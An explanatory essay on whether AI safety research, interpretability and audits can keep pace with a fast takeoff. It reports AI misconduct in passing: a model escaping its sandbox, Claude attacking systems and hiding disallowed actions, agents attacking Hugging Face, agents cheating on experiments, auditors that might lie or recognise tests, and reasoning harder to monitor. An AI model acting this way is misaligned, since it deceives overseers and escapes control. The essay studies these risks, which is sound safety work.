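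The critic who complained about poor supervision rejects the whole picture for a different reason. He thinks no method that companies actually use has a real chance of scaling to superintelligence, so he sees little point in asking when the methods will break. Christiano answers that companies are far from the limits of existing methods and could push them much harder. They disagree partly about what counts as a working method today. Neither position gives a reason to expect a visible warning before the methods break, and in a fast takeoff there would be little time to build a replacement afterwards.

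### What Google DeepMind's plan assumes

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), explicitly depends on gradual progress. Shah and colleagues assume that AI development will continue within the current paradigm and that capabilities won't stop at the human level. They also assume that nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive, so safety measures should be ready at short notice, and that progress may accelerate as AI contributes to research. Their fifth assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that capabilities will improve roughly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase.

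Approximate continuity does not limit how fast models improve in calendar time. A laboratory that improves its models by 20% every two days satisfies it if its research effort grows to match, while one that waits three years and then improves them 237-fold in one training run probably does not.

The assumption lets Google DeepMind test its methods as it goes and discover mistakes in its own beliefs that only show up in stronger models. Its methods therefore only have to work for the next stretch of progress rather than for arbitrarily capable AI, with a margin for error that widens as progress becomes less predictable.

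In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), podcast host Daniel Filan and Albanie, who worked on this part of the plan, discuss how it would operate in a fast takeoff. Filan imagines safety measures that developers expect to work until research input has doubled. The developers start work on the next measures once input has grown by a factor of 1.3. They then have nearly four months to finish if a doubling takes six months, but about six days if it takes ten days.

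Filan suggested that people could not invent new safety measures every few days, so AI researchers would have to do much of the work. Albanie agreed that this would be "a fairly foundational component" when things move quickly. If the company could not become confident enough in this scheme, progress would have to stop. The answer is consistent, but it shifts the difficulty from research to management, because the company would have to halt just when its research was going fastest.

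Without approximate continuity, developers would have less time and might have no intermediate models on which to test their safety measures. If one training run could multiply capability by anything up to 100, they would have to prove before the run that their measures were adequate for a hundredfold gain. That is close to the problem of arbitrarily capable AI, which the assumption of continuity allowed them to put aside. The rule about stopping would also be less useful, since it depends on developers seeing that their safety measures are nearing their limit.

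The assumption about the current paradigm protects white-box methods less than it seems to. Albanie interprets it loosely, as progress that comes from learning, search and more computing power, and says that abandoning transformers would not break it. A new architecture could therefore satisfy all five assumptions and still make many interpretability tools obsolete. Filan applied a version of Laplace's rule to the paradigm itself. If it has lasted about twelve years, it has roughly a one in twelve chance of ending in any given year, and so about a 65% chance of lasting the five years that the assumption covers.

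### Can companies buy time?

AI companies began to slow themselves down briefly in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, for about eleven days.

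Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, that Amodei wanted to improve security and alignment, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each model that advances the frontier.

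The estimated effect is modest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The waiting periods in the table apply throughout takeoff.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
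|---|---|---|---|
| six-week training delay, once | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay achieves so little because research continues during it, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Waiting periods also have a limited effect, because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait falls well short of that.

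Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. The comparison fits Christiano's worry about methods that break at an unknown point, because driving more slowly helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to stop. Lifland likewise wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

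These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but not how much more developers would know by then. For gaining that knowledge, a waiting period is better than its 37-day delay suggests. During Anthropic's wait, the company can't use a new model to improve its successors' capabilities, but staff can still study it. Staff would have two weeks to refit their tools and run a short audit before the model began to influence the next one. A 60-day wait would be too short for an investigation as long as METR's, but 90 days would be enough.

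A six-week training delay gives Anthropic's researchers more time with models they already have, which may help them improve their tools, but they learn nothing about the model they haven't trained. The delay could even make the next step slightly larger, because the training run can use whatever the company discovers in the meantime. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a ban on large training runs would have a similar effect, because unused computing power would build up and make a jump more likely when the ban ended.

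Developers also have to spend the extra time on the right work. Amodei names operations, alignment, interpretability and testing as the priorities, according to NDTV Profit. Competition limits how much time any one company will give up for them. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build anything stronger. The first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

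OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such thresholds could limit the size of each step, which a waiting period can't do because the wait starts only after a model exists. But a small improvement in predicting text might bring a large and unexpected gain in some dangerous skill, so developers would have to show that equal changes in perplexity bring similar changes in what a model can do.

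## Can interpretability research keep pace with a fast takeoff?

Amodei wanted more time for interpretability well before Anthropic delayed any training. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years there would be a brain scan for AI that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, several years before the brain scan.

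He hoped to close the gap by "spending" a lead over China. If export controls on chips kept American companies one or two years ahead, they could use part of that time to get the scan working before they built anything much stronger. He now puts the lead at six to twelve months, which leaves less time for that work.

As of late 2026, interpretability tools find some problems, but Anthropic doesn't yet rely on them as its main defence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need for them, partly because Claude has attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. This is also getting harder to find out without interpretability tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6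 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Understanding in the wrong order

Soares had already given a reason to expect interpretability research to fall behind. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he accepts that people could probably work out what happens inside AI systems, which are easier to study than brains. But he expects researchers to learn how to make AI more capable from this work before they learn how to align it. For example, they might discover that two parts of a model do the same calculation, remove one, and have a cheaper model within weeks. To find out whether the model would betray its developers, researchers would have to understand many more parts and how those parts interact. Soares argues that people could reach alignment this way only if they stopped improving capabilities just as improvement became easier.

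There is some evidence that work on a model's internals can also improve capabilities. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* promises finer control of training and more efficient ways to copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and both would interest a company that cared only about capability. When GPT-6 Astra repaired a small language model by working on its internals, the model's mathematics score rose.

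Work on capabilities can also make models easier to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that design changes meant to help deep layers learn also made their neurons easier to read. Some interpretability research has to wait for new capabilities, because nobody can study a behaviour that no model yet shows. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that research on how models recognise tests became possible only once models were good at it.

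Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assessing how major algorithmic advances affect safety and monitoring before it uses them in training. If a new design made activations unreadable, the company would at least find out before building its next model around it. Its decision about whether to give up the design would then depend as much on commercial considerations as on scientific ones.

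Soares also doubts that the first good theory of how AI thinks would be good enough. Newton's mechanics passed every test for two centuries and still failed at very high speeds. Physicists could learn from that failure and try again, but a theory of superintelligent AI would have no room for mistakes, which is the problem Carlsmith describes.

### The same AI on both sides

The main hope for keeping up is that the AI systems that speed up capability research will also speed up interpretability. These systems would have few human researchers to replace. Eric Ho, who wrote Goodfire's essay, guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August.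 One per cent of those agents would be about 300, more than twice the number of researchers Ho guessed, although one agent may do much less than one researcher.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

Agents have been useful for labelling longer than for any other interpretability task. Anthropic found more than 30 million components in Claude 3 Sonnet and had an AI system work out what they meant, which would have taken a human team lifetimes. Amodei thought a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make those components a small part of the whole.

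Explaining how the parts of a network work together is harder. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language model agents on 84 small transformers. Each transformer carried out a short program, such as counting or sorting, so the researchers knew in advance how it worked. They gave the agent the parts of the network that mattered. The agent watched a part's activations, proposed what the part did, and tested the proposal by switching the part off or changing its activations. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried another.

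| Model running the agent | Right type of role for a part | Right description of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. When judges graded the agents' written descriptions of each part, the best average was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations but later designed incomplete tests, wrote faulty code or left a question unresolved. On a real Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, Claude explained 8 of 10 parts correctly.

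*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published analyses by human experts. The agent did fairly well, but the comparison was a poor test. The agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Experts had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. When they gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, it did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

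Agents can run whole audits as well. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An investigating agent found the behaviour most often when it had black-box tools that helped it question the model. A few months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents using their activation-to-text method investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than other agents did. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show which kind of tool is better.

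Alignment training, which needs access to the weights but no understanding of them, has been easier to automate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Methods from 28 human researchers did worse, but each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after submitting it, while the agents could try repeatedly for up to two days.

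The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The winning method from an earlier experiment transferred less well. That experiment measured how much of a strong model's ability a weaker teacher could bring out, scored from 0 to 1. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two people had reached 0.23 in seven. When Anthropic tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

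### How much faster could the whole run?

Amdahl's law, which already applies to code review at Anthropic, gives a way to estimate the effect of the work that agents can't do. Let h be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, and suppose that AI makes the rest run a times faster. Then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a}$$

Suppose h is the share of a project that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest a times faster. If a is 30 and h is 0.1, then in a ten-day project, one day of work still takes a day and the other nine take a total of 0.3 days. The project takes 1.3 days, which is about 7.7 times faster. If h is 0.3, it takes about 3.2 days, and the speed-up is only about 3.1. Faster AI can't raise the overall speed-up above 1/h.

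Twenty months have passed since Amodei made his bet in the essay, so 40 to 100 months of research remain if he was right about the pace at that time. The table shows how long this would take under the formula with a = 30.

| Share AI can't shorten (h) | Overall speed-up | 40 months of research | 100 months of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 7.7 | 5 months | 13 months |
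| 30% | 3.1 | 13 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 1.9 | 21 months | 52 months |

A two-month takeoff, like the one at the laboratory with a new model every two days, would be long enough only if Amodei's shortest estimate were right and AI could speed up about 98% of the work. A three-year takeoff would be long enough in most of these cases. The research would take somewhat less time than the table suggests if people can judge one result while agents work on the next, and more time if the models keep changing in ways that require new research.

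Capability research speeds up at the same time, and if both speed up by the same factor, whichever would have finished first still does. Suppose that at today's pace the scan needs 40 months and dangerous models need 24. With everything ten times faster, the scan takes 4 months and the models take 2.4. Now suppose h is 0.3 for interpretability and 0.1 for capabilities. The scan then takes 13 months and the models take 3, so the scan is ready about ten months after the models. For the scan to be ready first, interpretability would need a speed-up at least 1.7 times as large as that of capability research.

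Interpretability research probably has a larger h than capability research at present. An agent can time training code to check whether it has made the code faster, but it often has no right answer to compare with when it explains a model. Capability research also has slow parts, such as large training runs. If chips became its main limit, interpretability could catch up.

### What stays slow?

Human judgement is the most obvious candidate. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after looking at poor data, and both stopped with more than half their budget for AI services unspent. Chen and colleagues found that starting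 from human ideas didn't improve their agents' results, but those agents had benchmarks to aim at. People seem to contribute most where nobody has yet defined success, as in much of interpretability today.

A shortage of computing power can slow interpretability research even when AI does all the thinking. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a small METR team had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services and had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher limits, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. During a takeoff, agents doing capability research would compete for the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*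 proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, which might show outsiders whether safety work is getting a fair share.

Researchers also need access to the newest model, which those outside the companies now get through contracts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. The four include Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will monitor training runs, and Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. A two-month takeoff would be over before Apollo's team finished, but signing an agreement in advance at least avoids weeks of negotiation during the takeoff.

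Inside Anthropic, the 14-day wait raises *a* for safety researchers, because they can use each new model as an assistant before capabilities researchers can. Tech Trenches' sharply critical *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Soares's ordering objection makes this a real difficulty, because discovering that a model does the same calculation twice is both safety and capabilities research.

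Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, many of them on security rather than interpretability. More people can reduce the time that human work takes when they can judge results in parallel, but they help less when a decision has to wait for the previous result.

### Trusting an AI to explain an AI

The human share would shrink much further if AI systems both did the research and judged it. People would then have to trust one AI's account of another, or of a copy of itself. The Hugging Face investigators were already close to having to do this. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because reading everything themselves was "completely infeasible". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their report on whether the model had lied to them: "we are not confident we would have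 detected it if it occurred." Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expected that to change.

Agents also cheat in ordinary ways, such as repeating a method until random variation produces a good score. Checks on Chen and colleagues' experiment flagged 39 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4%) for tricks like this. At that rate, 30,000 runs would include about 730 cheats, plus any the checks missed.

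One remedy is to use a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, perhaps because it isn't capable of subtle deception. In an encouraging example reported by Diario TI, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's finished Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had a score to guide it and was not far behind the model it was improving. After a large jump in capability, the best trusted model might not understand what it was reading.

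Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening on the model. If an AI reports that one part of a network carries the name of the person in a sentence, researchers can replace that part's activations with those from a sentence about someone else. If the explanation is right, the model should answer with the other name. This test doesn't depend on the honesty of the AI that gave the explanation. Haklay and colleagues propose a similar check that needs no expert answers. If an agent describes two parts as doing the same job, swapping them should make little difference.

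Such tests are good at exposing false explanations but often miss incomplete ones. A dishonest AI could describe 99 parts of a network accurately and leave out the one that mattered. Someone also has to design the tests. Khan and colleagues' agents were weakest at this, and if people do it instead, h goes up again.

Planted facts deal with omissions better. Researchers can hide a problem in a model, give the model to an AI auditor, and see whether the auditor reports the problem. Anthropic did this with human teams before Amodei wrote his essay, and several teams found the hidden problem, some using interpretability tools. If an AI auditor concealed one problem in ten at random, twenty tests would have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. But an auditor that recognised the tests could be honest in all twenty and lie about the next real model. Planted facts therefore measure an auditor's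 skill better than its honesty, unless the auditor can't tell planted problems from real ones.

### Should research today assume a fast takeoff?

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical safety research should concentrate on fast takeoffs because they leave less time for anyone else to do the work. In a slow takeoff, public concern might produce hundreds of times as much safety research as people had done before. One more project now would hardly matter in a slow takeoff, but could matter a great deal in a fast one.

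A simple model shows the strength of the argument. Suppose every doubling of the total amount of research brings the same benefit, and that people complete 100 projects by the end of a fast takeoff or 10,000 by the end of a slow one. An extra project then brings about 100 times as much benefit in the fast case. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10% and the chance of a slow one is 90%, the fast case contributes about 11 times as much to the project's expected benefit.

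The result depends on the assumption about doublings. A reader asked whether it would still hold for someone very pessimistic about fast takeoffs. If any benefit required at least 1,000 projects, going from 100 to 101 would achieve nothing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's side accepted some adjustment for this but thought it should be modest, because no estimate of the problem's difficulty was very robust.

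Their essay itself raises another objection, that early research is nearsighted because nobody knows what form powerful AI will take. Work done now may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers could redirect their efforts as that form became clearer, which the essay suggests might make their work several times more valuable. They would have to rely on guesses made years earlier if the takeoff were fast.

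The essay also counts mainly human work, and agents could do a great deal of research during even a short takeoff. This leaves less reason to do now what agents will soon do in bulk, such as labelling more neurons, and more reason to prepare what they lack. With h at 0.3, making the AI ten times faster, so that a rises from 30 to 300, raises the overall speed-up only from 3.1 to 3.3. Reducing h to 0.1 while a stays at 30 raises it to 7.7. People could reduce h by working before a takeoff on models with planted problems, agreed measures of success and standing access to new models. Most of these would also be useful in a slow takeoff.

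Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their advice to technical research. They think it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because people's decisions may affect how fast takeoff is. They would generally push for a slow one. They suggest that people should perhaps prefer an AI modelled on the brain, which would be harder to understand and control but might, for the same reason, be worse at improving itself. Byrnes, however, expects brain-like AGI to become superintelligent very quickly without having to redesign itself, which would remove that advantage.

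## Can looking inside a model warn of a sudden jump before it happens?

Tests of behaviour may give no warning of a jump in capability, because a model can fail a task completely until shortly before it masters it. But gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so the mechanism behind a new ability might grow for some time before the ability appears. A measurement that tracks this hidden growth is called a progress measure. Progress measures for dangerous abilities could give developers time to prepare for some jumps that would otherwise seem sudden.

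### How a small network learned to add

The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

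The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers a and b means combining two rotations. It then scores every candidate answer c, approximately as

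$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where each k is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the number goes from 0 to 113. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a wrong answer can do almost as well on one of them. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too low scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, it scores about 1.4, and the right answer scores 5.

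When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The researchers then looked back over the training run using two progress measures based on loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training sums, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

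| Passes through the data | What happens inside | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | the network memorises its examples | low |
| 1,400–9,400 | the general method grows | still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | the memorised answers fade | rises to nearly 100% |

The memorised answers fade because training shrinks the weights a little at each step, and the general method works with smaller weights than memorising does. The two measures changed for about 8,000 passes while the test scores stayed flat.

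This would not have worked as a warning at the time, because the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to measure. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, so a measure built for one mechanism could miss another.

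### The sudden arrival of induction heads

Language models also go through a sudden change, which researchers have traced to the formation of induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once induction heads have formed, a model is better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it comes up again, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

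Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and abruptly, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this period, they gave the correct 500th token of a text, on a geometric average, less than 1.2 times the probability they gave the correct 50th. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.5. One-layer models showed no such change until the researchers altered their design so that a single layer could form induction heads. The evidence for the largest models is weaker, because it is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 points in training.

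An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the token before it was. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in the training of a small language model, and previous-token heads begin to form one stage before induction heads. If they reliably form first, they could serve as a warning that induction heads will follow.

### Are sudden abilities real?

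Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. They argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, then as its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, its share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%.

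When this explains a jump, developers can get warning from partial scores without looking inside the model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which continuous scores made five standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the computing power.

Some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps under smoother scores, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also argues against one smooth score, which judges multiple-choice answers by the probability of the correct option alone. A model could raise that probability from 10% to 25% just by learning that the answer must be one of four letters, and it would still be guessing.

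Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both views in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They propose that on some tasks, each model either acquires the skill or doesn't, but the chance of acquiring it can rise gradually with size. They partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times, with different random weights each time, and retrained every copy on the same mixture of data. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored close to 0%. The gap between the two groups remained under a continuous score. A model three times the size learned the format consistently.

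Companies usually train one model at each size, so they could mistake a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill for a sudden jump in ability. If a small model has a 10% chance of learning a dangerous skill, one training run will probably miss it, but ten runs have about a 65% chance of producing it at least once. Repeating small runs could therefore give some warning about a larger model. It wouldn't help if the small models were below the minimum size needed to learn the skill, and Zhao and colleagues found such minimums in their artificial tasks.

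### Forecasts from inside a training run

Chance also affects when a skill appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. The same skill appeared abruptly at different times in different runs, but on average it appeared earlier in larger models. The researchers then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after a skill appeared and imposed them on the version saved just before. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else the skill required. The test can't be run before the skill appears, because the attention patterns have to be copied from the later version.

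For induction heads, people can now make real forecasts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of weight updates before they form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of texts in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The rule held for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and size made no significant difference. Developers can apply it before training starts, but its discovery depended on knowing what an induction head is and watching many runs.

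Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further by predicting when induction would emerge in individual runs. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and raised an alarm when a previous-token head passed a set strength. Induction emerged a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the run. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice. In a further test on two new set-ups, with the settings fixed in advance, the forecast intervals contained the true time in 19 of 20 runs.

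Howe also tested for false alarms, using runs in which induction could not develop. The alarm did not go off in the first set of these runs. It went off in all ten that used another artificial language, in which previous-token heads were useful for a different reason. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm required early signs of induction as well as a previous-token head. A company would find this test hard to copy because it usually trains its largest model only once and has no version that cannot develop the dangerous ability.

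Published checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, show the same order in larger models. The OLMo-2 model that Howe examined had the previous-token head after 1 billion tokens but couldn't copy repeated text until the next checkpoint. But those models had at most about 1 billion weights, and Howe made forecasts in language models only for induction.

### What larger models have added

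In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) found a local form of grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. This suggests that grokking is not limited to small networks that see the same examples thousands of times, since language models see most of their text about once. OLMoE memorised different groups of text at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved after a delay, which was longer for harder material. During the delay, the routes that different texts took through the model's experts became more alike. This similarity closely tracked later test results and took almost no computation to measure. It is a useful gauge of general progress, but Li and colleagues did not use it to forecast when a particular ability would appear.

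Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers and tracked a sparse autoencoder component that they associated with a "toxic persona". The component became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared in their tests only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

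The researchers suggest building an early warning system from such components. The experiment shows that the component is more sensitive than the tests, but not how early it would give warning during a single training run, because the models with 5% and 25% bad data came from separate runs. The researchers had also already seen the misbehaviour and used it to find the component. They describe this as a relatively easy case because the retraining was brief and left most of the model unchanged.

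### Can a general measure replace a known circuit?

Developmental interpretability studies how a model's mechanisms form during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Kendiukhov compares studying finished models to an autopsy and hopes that watching models develop will let people intervene in time. In practice, researchers often still start from the behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) first looked for abrupt changes in grammar scores and activations, then chose which checkpoints to study in detail.

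A measure that worked without a known circuit would be far more useful for warning. The main candidate comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how many settings of a model's weights do equally well. Its local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of weight settings within a small loss ε of the best one shrinks as ε does:

$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

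Each weight that the data determines adds ½ to λ. In the earlier two-weight example, the weight of the idle hidden circuit doesn't affect the loss, so λ is ½. If training starts to use that circuit and fixes its weight, λ rises to 1. A change in λ can therefore be a sign that a model is reorganising. However, a hidden circuit that training never activates adds nothing to λ, so measuring λ would not detect it, which is a serious gap for alignment.

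Timaeus, a research organisation that works on this theory, reports using the theory's techniques on models with billions of weights, but the readings are hard to interpret. Researchers found the last of the five stages in *Embryology of a Language Model* to be distinct, but had not determined what mainly changed in it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to check the measure against. It also asks whether λ reveals anything that simpler measures of the loss's curvature don't.

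### Which kinds of jump could give warning?

The best chance of a warning is when the jump happens within a single training run. The checkpoints then all come from the same model, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that such checkpoints predict what the final model will memorise better than smaller finished models do. In Howe's experiments, the ability appeared after about 19% more training than the model had received when the alarm went off. If that ratio held for a large model, an alarm on day 40 would come about eight days before the ability. That is enough time to pause the run, but a two-week audit would finish in time only if the developers paused it.

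Researchers would still need to know what to watch for. Test recognition is a promising case, because Anthropic's researchers have already found a direction for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. They could refit that direction at each checkpoint of a new model and see when it strengthens. They could not do this for an ability that no model has yet shown, because they would have no examples to fit a direction to.

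Warning is harder when AI research is automated. A jump from one separately trained model to the next doesn't happen inside any run, so developers can only watch the new model's own training. By Howe's ratio, a two-day run would give them less than eight hours' notice. Having many similar runs would help them calibrate an alarm. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled, so automated researchers that kept changing the training method could repeatedly invalidate the calibration. A gain from better scaffolding would involve no training to watch. Warning is plausible for a few well-studied abilities, provided that software can stop a run without waiting for people.

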